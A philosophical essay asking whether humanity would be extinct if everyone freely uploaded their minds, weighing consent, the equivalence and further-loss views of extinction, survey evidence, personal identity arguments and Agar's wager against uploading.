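In the comments on Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), William Kiely objected to the definition, complaining that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question. Under it, he said, AI could wipe out biological humans this century and it would not count as extinction, provided the AI lasted. He ignored the footnote when he voted. Tremlett, who ran the thread, agreed that there was a problem and proposed counting a world with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world where humans had given way to AI that was intelligent but not conscious or morally valuable as extinction.

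Half an hour later Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on existential risk with Ord, objected to "baking judgements about what's morally valuable into the question". He thought people who believe in objective moral truths could perhaps accept this, but some of those who don't might disagree forever about what counts as extinction. He also asked whether a little moral value in some small component of a vast AI system would be enough for the outcome to count as survival rather than extinction.

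The debate had already produced an example of the disagreement he feared. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), held the day before, a participant called finm put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because it wouldn't be extinction if AI survived. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90% without one, and doubted that our AI successors would count as life or matter morally. They may well have disagreed about other things, but much of the gap comes from their different views on whether AI successors count.

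The result could be just as awkward with uploads, because we would have to settle whether minds on computers have moral worth before deciding whether humanity was extinct. Two people might agree on every fact about the free case, including that the uploads are conscious, and still disagree about extinction because only one of them thought the uploads had moral worth.

Greaves had considered a related worry two years earlier, after Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. She replied that people with different values will disagree whichever kind of definition they use. Either they agree about which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those are, or they agree that existential catastrophes are very bad and disagree about which events qualify. She saw no clear reason to prefer one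 kind of disagreement to the other.

For "existential catastrophe" that seems fair, since the phrase already contains a verdict. It is less persuasive for "extinction", which people expect to be able to check. But Greaves also describes a technique that largely meets the objection, which is to replace a moral term in a definition with a descriptive one that we believe picks out the cases we care about. For example, legislators set the voting age at eighteen because of their views about maturity and fairness, but a clerk needs only a date of birth to apply it. In the same way, "morally valuable digital minds" could become "conscious digital minds". We might struggle to find out whether a mind is conscious, but people who disagree about morality could at least agree on what they were trying to find out. Cotton-Barratt's small component would still need a threshold, just as forecasters counting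 biological humans need one for the last few holdouts.

Cotton-Barratt suggested debating a different question, based on four things MacAskill had said people might work on: making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. The debate would be between the first two and the last two. "Better" is still a moral term, but nobody would have to use it to decide who was extinct. MacAskill's definition of human extinction also avoids the problem, because whether a mind belongs to the human lineage depends on where it came from. So a person can fully accept Cotton-Barratt's objection and still hold that humanity survives in the free case.

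Counting uploads as part of the human lineage while excluding other AI still requires a judgment. Language models also come from us, since they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and someone might ask why they are not our descendants too. The best answer is that an upload carries on a particular person's memories, plans and attachments, which a model trained on many people's writing does not do.

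## The view that consent decides the matter

Many people will see nothing to object to in the free case, since everyone chose to upload. They might think that humanity has not gone extinct, because it chose its new form. Or they might grant that it has gone extinct but think that nothing bad happened and nobody did anything wrong. The second claim is much easier to defend than the first.

### Survival by choice

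Isaac King wrote the first claim into a prediction market question, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*. He promises to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that count as experts. He will ask them what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing humanity's extinction, or something worse, before 2075. His definition of "humanity" includes any non-biological successors that biological humans "voluntarily turned into". The Metaculus rules exclude all emulated minds, so if everyone freely uploaded in 2060, humanity would be extinct on Metaculus's definition but not on King's.

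Under King's definition, people must *turn into* the successors, which rules out a machine built from scratch, even if everyone welcomes it as a replacement. They must also do so voluntarily, which rules out forced uploading. MacAskill's concept of the human lineage similarly includes uploads and excludes other AI, but it includes uploads even if the people uploaded did not consent.

King gives no reason for the second condition, but there is an obvious practical one. His question is about how much people should have worried about AI. Counting forced uploading by an AI as survival would leave out something people were right to fear, and counting it as extinction when everyone uploaded willingly would be a false alarm. The word "voluntarily" avoids both mistakes, so a forecaster can have good reason to use it without believing that consent affects whether humanity still exists.

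A more philosophical reason would be that humanity makes a chosen change itself, while an imposed one happens to it. States give this idea some support. When a country adopts a new constitution by its own procedures, we usually say that the same state has reformed itself. When a conqueror writes the constitution, historians may say that a new state replaced the old one, even if the towns, the people and most of the laws stayed the same. So whether a state survives can depend on who made the change. If humanity is like a state, it would survive free uploading as a state survives reform, but forced uploading could end it as conquest can end a state.

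But a state consists partly of its authority to make decisions, so a conqueror can destroy it by taking that authority away. Humanity has no such authority to lose. For most of its history, it lived in scattered bands that had never heard of each other. It is more like the French people, who can survive the conquest of the French state. Whether billions of separate choices could ever add up to a decision by humanity is a further question.

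The condition also gives strange results when only some people consent. Suppose half of humanity chooses to upload and a government uploads the other half by force. A woman signs the consent form, but soldiers take her husband to the clinic. Both remember their wedding afterward, yet on King's wording only she belongs to humanity. It would be perverse to exclude him because he was the victim of a crime.

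We could avoid this by applying the test to everyone at once, so that humanity survives if enough people chose to upload, but then the couple's status depends on what happened to strangers. If the threshold is a majority, both of them are human if soldiers forced 49% of people to upload, and neither is if soldiers forced 51%. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because if one volunteer is enough, humanity survives even when everyone else was forced.

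Consent is also not enough for survival. In the childless case, everyone consents and humanity still dies out. King could get the result he presumably wants by counting all uploads as humanity and listing forced uploading as a separate bad outcome.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Two things might be bad about extinction, and separating them helps in asking whether consent makes it acceptable. Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows, much as one might distinguish dying from being dead. A person may dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both.

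Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. On the *equivalence view*, nothing else about extinction can be bad. If a plague killed everyone, it would be terrible for the same reasons as any other plague, but with the most victims possible. If people stopped having children, extinction would just be the result of enough of them making a choice that we accept from any single couple.

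Torres gives the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1967 work as an example. Narveson is a utilitarian, so he wants people to be as happy as possible, but in his *person-affecting* version of the theory, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A couple who decide not to have a child make no child worse off, because there is no child. The same is true if every couple decides this way. Narveson concludes that we have no obligation to keep the species going.

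Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion about wrongness in a 2017 paper, which Torres quotes. She relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only because of how it would affect them, not because of how it would affect others or the world. Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it "had no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests", so the extinction would not be wrong. Her argument assumes that people who never come to exist have no complaint. A critic could accept contractualism but deny that assumption, since the theory does not obviously rule out giving possible people a claim to be born.

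This argument makes Finneron-Burns's view seem less extreme. She ranks a world of uploads no higher than human extinction, but if extinction need not be wrong, she can say that humanity would end if everyone uploaded freely and that nobody would have done wrong.

Narveson and Finneron-Burns would both accept the free case, but consent matters to them in different ways. Suppose someone uploads everyone painlessly in their sleep, and they soon prefer their new lives to their old ones. If they are still the same people, it is hard to say who is worse off, so a theory based only on harm gives little reason for regret. A contractualist can object that people have an interest in deciding such things for themselves, and that any of them could reasonably reject a principle allowing strangers to decide for them. Consent therefore bears more directly on whether someone was wronged than on whether the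 outcome was bad. For example, a broken nose is still bad for a boxer who agreed to the fight, even though he may have no complaint about it.

Torres is not consistent about whether the equivalence view counts deaths that people choose. The paper's formal statement refers to suffering and "involuntary premature death", but a later summary refers only to suffering and lives cut short, without the word "involuntary". Both versions count deaths from a plague, but if a destructive scan kills the person, only the formal statement would leave out the billions of chosen deaths in the free case.

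Someone who holds the equivalence view must also count what people feel as the end approaches. Torres argues that extinction could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, the sole survivor of a pandemic is distraught with loneliness. Scheffler thinks that if people knew humanity would soon end, many would lose heart and stop caring about much of what gives their lives value.

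Even a voluntary extinction might be hard on the people living through it. In the childless case, the last generation grows old with nobody younger to look after it, and a novelist knows that her book will soon have no readers. In the free case, the last biological human has billions of uploads to talk to, probably including her own parents, and a novelist will still have readers. So even if what happens after extinction doesn't matter, as the equivalence view holds, the free case may be better than the childless case.

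### What the uploads would save

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he wrote that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". According to Torres, he was probably the first to say explicitly that extinction could be terrible even if nothing was wrong with how it came about. This is the *further-loss view*, on which humanity's absence is a loss beyond any harm done in dying out. It implies that the loss is just as large even if everyone freely chooses not to have children.

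Derek Parfit made the further-loss view famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, even though the smaller war would already kill nearly everyone. His reason was that its survivors could rebuild, while a war that killed everyone would leave no future at all.

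The comparison changes if people are uploaded rather than killed. Suppose 99% of people have uploaded in one world and everyone has in another. The last 1% may care a great deal about which world they live in, but humanity's science, friendships and future happiness do not depend on them, because the uploads can carry these on. Someone who shares Parfit's concern for the future therefore has no special reason to care whether the last 1% upload, but someone attached to the species has a strong reason, because the number of biological humans would fall from eighty million to zero.

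Torres lists several things that extinction might take away. The table adds the species itself to this list and compares the childless and free cases on each item, assuming that the uploads are conscious.

| What we might lose | Childless case | Free case |
|---|---|---|
| Happy lives in the future | Lost | Kept, if the uploads live long or make new minds |
| The chance to become something better than human | Lost | Kept, and perhaps partly achieved |
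| Unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe | Lost | Kept |
| Perhaps the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons | Lost | Kept |
| Art, friendship, jokes and family celebrations | Lost | Mostly kept |
| Living memory of people who have died | Lost | Kept |
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Lost | Lost |

Further-loss theorists can regret the childless case whatever they value, but they will disagree about the free case. It is hard to tell whether some of the things they value would survive uploading. Scheffler mentions graceful dancing, which uploads could do only in robot or simulated bodies, and a family celebration may not be the same when no child has come to one for three hundred years. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that morality would disappear if humans did, because we are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what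 they do. Uploads could still take responsibility, but it is less clear that Jonas would have accepted responsibility that existed in a computer.

Sidgwick was a total utilitarian, so he feared the loss of happiness, and uploads can be happy. Some people who share his theory have estimated how many future lives are at stake. Torres reports Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. A much larger estimate, popular with *longtermists*, who give great weight to the distant future, is at least 10^58 digital people living in vast computer simulations. For a total utilitarian who accepts the larger figure, nearly all the value of the future depends on minds running on computers, and the end of biological humanity would hardly matter by comparison.

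If, by Sidgwick's reasoning, it would be wrong for a generation to choose to have no children, it may also be wrong for everyone to stay biological forever and create no digital minds, even if they all chose this freely. Both choices lead to a future with far fewer happy lives. On this view, the number of happy lives is what matters, so consent doesn't settle whether either choice is right.

If the uploads are not conscious, most of what the table lists as kept is lost. Everyone might have consented in the sincere belief that they would wake up as uploads, but as much would be lost as if they had been forced.

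### Voluntary succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, a method of teaching machines by trial and reward, thinks that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or other body decides for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

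It is hard to see how succession could be both inevitable and fully voluntary. A tenant may be glad to leave a building that is due for demolition, but the building will come down either way. Sutton's first reason also makes it difficult for humanity as a whole to agree to anything. Each person's own part in the change, such as whether to upload, can still be voluntary. It is voluntary in the free case, but it is less clear that people still choose freely once the alternatives have started to disappear.

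Sutton also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to think of AIs as part of humanity, and that we could either celebrate them as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel replied that counting successors as human isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton's choice is about how to regard the successors, whereas King's condition is about how they came to exist. If Sutton is right, people could decide to count even the victims of forced uploading as human.

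The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should arrange our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller starts from the widely held view that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice also affects which people will exist. For instance, it is wrong to profit from heating the planet even if the people who suffer from it would otherwise never have been born.

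Shiller then argues that we cannot easily accept this principle and reject its counterpart, that we should greatly improve future lives when we would sacrifice comparatively little. He assumes that we will be able to build conscious creatures without our ageing bodies, our cruelty or our biases. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could do more good by supporting such creatures, so the generous thing would be to let them replace us.

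He rules out force and suicide. He imagines that people might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation might be much smaller than the last. He allows that people who want natural children may have a right to them. He says that making way would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he does not say that we would be obliged to do it.

In Shiller's argument, consent at most limits how replacement may happen. The reason for replacement is that future lives would be better, and that reason would remain even if everybody refused. If humanity freely decided to carry on as before, Shiller would have to say that it had passed up a chance to do something good, while someone who thought that consent decided the matter would have no such criticism. And if everyone agreed to hand the Earth over to creatures with miserable lives, their agreement would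 give Shiller no reason to approve.

People's wishes can also affect whether Shiller's argument applies, because his principle covers only cases where we can help future generations with little sacrifice, and people replaced against their will would suffer. But he expects the benefits to continue for generation after generation, so the misery of one reluctant generation might still seem a small sacrifice. The argument stops short of justifying force only because Shiller separately states that he is not proposing it.

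Mass uploading would not give Shiller everything he wants either. Uploads don't age or need farmland, but they are assumed to decide as their originals did, so some would still be rash and cruel. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to build new minds without our faults than to fix ours. Unless uploads turned out to be much easier to improve than brains, his argument might also imply that they should give way to new minds.

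Consent has a similar role for some people who want humanity to end without any successors. The philosopher David Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a harm. According to Torres, he accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". So for Benatar, consent affects how humanity may end, but it is not why he thinks humanity should end. Voluntary mass uploading would probably disappoint him if the uploads created new minds.

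### How people judge extinction when nobody dies early

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on 1,251 people in Britain. Some of them compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the first or the second step was the greater difference. Of 213 people, 50 (23%) chose the second step, from 80% to 100%, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

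Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. Another was about zebras rather than people. A third included a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and excellent future if it survived. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who did |
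|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would have an excellent future | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version is closest to the childless case. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States the increase was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues think that people who imagine a deadly catastrophe concentrate on its victims, so killing 80% seems almost as bad as killing everyone. They think that when there are no deaths to consider, more people notice what is special about having no future.

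That explanation supports the further-loss view, but the equivalence view can explain the result too. If 80% of people are infertile, they can still live among other people's children and have nurses when they are old. If everyone is infertile, the last generation will have neither. Some participants may have been thinking of that generation rather than the lost future. The answers also show only which step seemed larger. A participant could find extinction uniquely bad in the infertility version and still think the whole disaster far milder than one that killed people.

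The infertility version reveals little about consent. Its outcome resembles that of the childless case, but these people didn't choose it. A catastrophe made them infertile, and many of them presumably wanted children.

The large effect of an excellent future suggests that many people care about what humanity would miss out on. But participants in this version were also told that extinction would mean no more humans and the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. The experiment cannot show which of these two losses bothered people more, and in the free case the humans are gone but the knowledge and culture remain.

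In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China a simpler question. In three surveys, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. American participants rated a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad. This suggests that many people do not hold the equivalence view, though a painless extinction can still be involuntary and cut lives short.

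When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Uploads would preserve the progress, and in the free case nobody would have to die in pain. Whether uploading would fail future generations depends partly on whether new minds on computers would count as a generation.

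Neither study included an extinction that people had chosen or one that left uploads behind. An experiment could vary both by asking people to compare the free, forced and childless cases with a fourth, in which someone secretly sterilizes everyone. The answers would show how much people's judgments depend on the uploads and how much on consent.

Many participants might not regard the uploads as people. Lucius Caviola, who worked on both studies, says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. People might be more willing to consider an upload conscious if it was of someone they had known. But if a participant thinks that nothing running on a computer can be conscious, then for them the case in which everyone uploads freely ends with nobody left, and everyone's consent would only mean that they had all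 made the same mistake.

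## The view that uploading is death, even when chosen

People who upload expect to wake up afterward, but uploading would kill them in either of two cases. The upload might be conscious but be a different person, who has the dead person's memories and mistakes them for her own. Or it might have no experiences at all, even though it talks about remembering its childhood.

The objection that uploading kills people is different from the objection that it would end the human species. Someone who is attached to *Homo sapiens* can object to losing the species and still accept that everyone survives uploading. On the death view, everyone who uploads dies, even if they chose it freely and their uploads seem happy.

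### Conscious strangers

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person, but he doubts that the person could be you. If technicians can copy the information in your brain to one computer, they can copy it to two. Both uploads would remember your life, and both would have got their memories from you in the same way, so nothing could make only one of them you. They can't both be you, because they are two people and you are one, so neither is you. A single upload is made by the same procedure, so Olson concludes that it wouldn't be you either.

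The usual answer is that you survive as long as there is only one upload. Olson finds this arbitrary. Suppose a technician starts your upload, and at the same moment a colleague in another city starts a second one from the same scan. If the usual answer were right, the colleague would have prevented you from surviving, though she did nothing to you or to the first upload.

Chalmers thinks optimists do better to borrow an idea from Parfit, who considered a person whose two brain hemispheres kept working in separate bodies. Parfit suggested that the person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but that what matters in survival holds for both. An upload might likewise preserve everything you had reason to care about without strictly being you. This view has a problem when the original is still alive, because BioDave (the original) and DigiDave (the upload) would then seem to have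 equal claims to Dave's house and friends.

In Olson's other puzzle, someone finds a scan of the brain of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica, because its members feel that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If that brings Wittgenstein back, there is no difference between reviving him and making a new person who resembles him.

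Olson thinks these puzzles reflect a deeper problem, since they arise just as much for a *Star Trek* teleporter. The physicist Mark Gubrud argues on the blog Futurisms that when we transfer information, we measure one thing and make matching changes in another, and no person travels between the two. He thinks that people who talk of moving a mind are relying on the idea of a soul, whatever they call it.

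Someone can believe that people would survive uploading without believing in souls. Perhaps a person is like a song, which can outlast the paper it was written on. But two choirs can sing the same song at once, and it is hard to believe that one person could live two lives at once.

### Uploads without experience

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that computers cannot think, and *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) applies it to uploads. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters, writes down the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. A native speaker outside would think that whoever was inside understood every word, yet Searle understands none of it. Computers also just manipulate symbols by rules, so he concludes that no computer understands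 anything, however well it talks.

One might object that the rule book covers only conversation, whereas an upload reproduces the workings of a brain. Searle answered this in 1980 by imagining the man in the room operating water pipes and valves that copied the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. He thought there would still be no understanding. This version is less convincing because a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding.

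Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a real computer. *Biological theorists* think consciousness is like wetness, so an upload could only imitate it, while *functionalists* think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so an upload with the right organization would be conscious. Chalmers leans toward the functionalists, and points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could.

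### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers uses gradual uploading to answer both forms of the death view. Suppose your neurons are replaced one at a time by devices that work exactly as they did. You behave as before, and at the end you still say you are conscious. If you are wrong, your consciousness must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, ended your whole inner life. If it disappeared gradually, there may have been a time when you saw only in black and white but still sincerely praised the red of a sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and thinks it far more plausible that you stay conscious throughout. If so, a destructive scan should also produce a conscious upload, provided the upload has the same organization as your brain.

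The argument works only if devices can do everything a neuron does. *only what is alive can be conscious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that they can: engineers designed computers to keep software separate from hardware, but brains evolved without any such design, and it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is.

Agar questions whether someone whose brain was being gradually replaced would notice their mind fading. He compares the process to Alzheimer's disease, in which people tend to discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone with perfect replacement parts would have no such failures to warn them that their mind was shrinking.

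Some stroke patients lose the left side of their visual world, often without realizing it, as the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) describes in *Killed by bad philosophy*. Hayworth is enthusiastic about uploading and uses these patients to make a different point, but their cases weaken Chalmers's argument a little by showing that a conscious person can be badly wrong about their own experience. They don't show that this could happen to someone whose brain, or its replacement, was working perfectly.

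Chalmers makes a parallel argument about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. It is natural to say that he is still Dave after each month. Anyone who denies this must say that some small replacement killed him, or that he died by degrees. Chalmers asks why, in that case, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains isn't slowly killing us too. Surgeons could then speed up the process to hours, minutes or seconds, until it hardly differed from replacing the brain all at once.

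A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages keep Dave alive. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced over several years is still the same ship, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and unsure about destructive uploading.

If he is right to distinguish gradual from destructive uploading, the choice of method could decide whether mass uploading kills billions of people or nobody. A cautious society would wait for the gradual method. But if destructive uploading arrives first, the earliest volunteers might use it, despite the greater danger, because it was the only method available. Waiting would gain nothing if Wiley and Koene are right that a person would survive both methods or neither.

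### Heirs, or nobody

If an upload is conscious but is a different person from the original, everyone who uploads dies and leaves an heir. Past generations also died and left heirs, so someone who accepts the lineage sense of extinction can agree that uploading is death and still say that humanity survives.

It would be a grim way to survive, though. Parents don't normally have to die for their children to live, but someone destructively scanned at thirty might lose fifty years of life. If people waited until they were dying, each would lose only a few days, and the free case would be much like the childless case with a population of heirs added. The heirs would be in a strange position, since a woman among them would remember a wedding she had never attended. Her husband, if he hadn't uploaded, would not know that his wife had died.

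If uploads have no experiences, then once everyone has uploaded, nothing will matter to anyone except animals. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a blog post about Hanson's book on emulations, calls this the biggest risk and treats even the chance of it as a reason not to upload. The computers would still be running, but the free case would otherwise end the same way as the childless case.

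The free case would be worse than the childless case in one respect, because nobody would see anything wrong. In the childless case, people can see the population shrinking and have several decades to change their minds. In the free case, clinics would record one success after another, and the uploads would go on writing novels and holding elections. One of them might even write a history of how humanity had conquered death.

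### What people would be agreeing to

Everyone in the free case is, by definition, well informed. If uploading is death, that condition is hard to meet, because anyone who expects to survive is wrong about the most important fact in the decision. Suppose a patient agrees to an injection that she and her doctor both believe will cure her, and it kills her. The doctor's honesty affects whether we blame him, but the patient still did not consent to her death. Likewise, people who upload in the false belief that they will survive have not consented to dying.

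Others might upload knowing that it will kill them. This would resemble suicide, with the upload as an heir. Whether the law should let anyone consent to it is a separate question. A dying novelist might have a good reason to do it if she wanted someone with her memories and style to finish her book. It is much harder to imagine billions of healthy people with good lives doing the same. Gubrud reports that David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, called a voluntary mass exit from the species "sociologically implausible to say the least".

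Many people would probably fall between these two groups, knowing that philosophers disagree, thinking they would probably survive, and deciding to take the chance. They consent to a gamble, as a patient does before a risky operation, and their consent can be valid even if the gamble goes badly. A follower of Parfit might agree that the upload won't strictly be her and not mind, because she cares only that someone carries on her memories and plans. The death view threatens her consent only if the upload turns out to have no experiences, since otherwise she is not mistaken about what will happen to her.

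### Agar's wager

Agar thinks that even people who expect to survive uploading should refuse it. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if you doubt that God exists. If you refuse, you live whether or not Searle is right that computers can't think, and you can still have any enhancement that leaves your brain intact. If you upload, you live and get far greater enhancements if Searle is wrong, but you die if he is right. Agar says that someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should still refuse, because of the 20% chance that uploading would kill them.

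This doesn't follow from the 20% risk alone. If we multiply values by probabilities and count death as zero, uploading is worth a 20% risk whenever life as an upload would be more than 1.25 times as good as your life otherwise would be, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. So Agar also has to argue that the gain would be modest. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will probably let people live for centuries in their own bodies, so they would lose little by refusing and a great deal by dying.

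He adds that very large benefits are worth less to people than their size suggests. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average. Similarly, someone who is already healthy, long-lived and quick at languages may have little use for a mind millions of times more powerful. She may even fear it if such a mind might stop caring about her children.

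Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. Agar had written in a 2010 book that the wager needed only a probability above zero that Searle was right. Levy objected that no one could follow that principle, because too many acts might kill us. According to an account on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his examples include crossing the road and getting a brain implant of the kind Agar seems to approve of, since replacing even one part of the brain might end consciousness. Levy also thought that uploading was less likely to be fatal than Agar supposed.

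Agar gave up the principle, according to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about the exchange. He agreed that the probabilities matter, because uploading, unlike Pascal's heaven, offers only a finite reward, but he argued that the risk was still high enough to make uploading irrational. He said you should take seriously the possibility that you are wrong when people who disagree with you know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a small sum of money if your philosophical beliefs are true, and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't accept the offer.

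The blog's author complains that this bet repeats the wager in a more general form. That seems correct, so the bet can't be independent support for the wager. It may still be a useful exercise for people who say they are certain, because they may find they are less certain when being wrong would kill them.

The wager is strongest in the free case, where people who decline to upload can have a good biological life. It weakens as biological life gets worse, and is much weaker for someone with nothing to lose. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a person dying of cancer, who would be trading certain death for possible death.

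### One risk shared by everyone

Agar and Levy discussed what one person should do, but the risk changes when everyone makes the same choice. To illustrate this, rather than to estimate the risk, we can use Agar's figure of 20% and a population of 8 billion.

Suppose the danger is technical, and each scan has an independent 20% chance of killing the person. About 1.6 billion people would die, and the total would almost certainly be within 150,000 of that number. Now suppose that every scan works as intended, but there is a 20% chance that uploading is itself death. Then either everyone who uploads dies or nobody does.

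| | Each scan has its own 20% risk | 20% chance that uploading is death as such |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 20% | 20% |
| Average number of deaths | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| What happens | About 1.6 billion people die | Nobody dies (80%) or all 8 billion do (20%) |
| Chance that no one survives | Practically zero | 20% |

Each person faces the same risk in both columns, so someone who cared only about the average number of deaths would have no preference between them. But on the further-loss view, it matters a great deal whether anyone is left. How much humanity stands to lose depends on which form of the death view might be true. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance that uploads are conscious strangers and a 5% chance that they have no experiences. If they are conscious strangers, 8 billion people die but their heirs carry on, so the chance of losing the whole future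 is only 5%.

People can therefore risk human extinction through choices that each look prudent. A man with a week to live loses almost nothing by uploading, even if it kills him, and Agar may have no objection to anyone's scan if everyone waits until then. But humanity would avoid the shared risk only if people also kept having biological children, and couples who trusted uploads to carry humanity on might see no need to. They would be risking the species on a theory of consciousness, probably without realizing it.

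Mass uploading could expose everyone who chooses it to the same mistake, much as many poor families in Ireland in the 1840s were exposed to the same blight because they depended on a single variety of potato. The crop was sensible for any one family, and they could see when it rotted. Clinics would also notice the deaths if scans failed independently, and would stop after the first few. But if uploading is itself death, there would be no visible failures to warn anyone.

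An obvious precaution is to keep some biological humans. A few million holdouts would barely lower the average number of deaths, but they would prevent the outcome in which nobody is left. The earlier conclusion that someone who shares Parfit's concern for the future has no special reason to care whether the last 1% upload therefore holds only if the uploads are certainly conscious. If there is even a 5% chance that they aren't, that person has a reason to want the last 1% to stay biological, since they might be the only people left.

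### Why asking the uploads would not settle it

In the basic scenario, families talk to their uploaded relatives, find them recognizably the same, and eventually upload too. These conversations are poor evidence that anyone has survived, though it is understandable that families find them reassuring.

Suppose you are 80% confident that a friend will survive uploading. Her upload will say "It's still me" whether or not she survives, because it reproduces the brain processes that would have made her say it. Since her upload is equally likely to say this either way, hearing it should leave you 80% confident, even if a billion other uploads say the same.

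The uploads need not be lying. A conscious stranger would sincerely remember being your friend, and an upload without experiences would examine itself in the same steps as your friend would and give the same answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent advocate of uploading, expects machines to convince us that they are conscious by making us laugh and cry, and by getting angry if we doubt them. Agar replies that Searle would expect this too.

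Uploads might disagree with each other. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. One respondent noted that a faithful upload of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic by definition, while an upload of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an upload. If so, uploads' opinions would mostly reflect what people had believed before they uploaded.

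Uploads' reports could reveal some failures. If uploads complained that music had lost its appeal, or couldn't remember their mothers, something would have gone wrong with the copying. But reports that nothing had changed would not rule out death. Agar imagines replacing the part of a person's brain that does arithmetic with an implant, then asking whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels any different. If the person says no, the implant may be thinking, or it may be calculating without thought and passing the answer to the conscious parts of the brain.

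Other people have brains like our own, and each of us knows from our own case that such a brain can be conscious. This gives us a reason not to treat other people as possible zombies, even though we can't observe their experiences any more than we can an upload's. Biological theorists think this similarity between brains is essential, and functionalists think it isn't. A functionalist can therefore accept an upload's report that it is conscious, but can't use that report to persuade a biological theorist.

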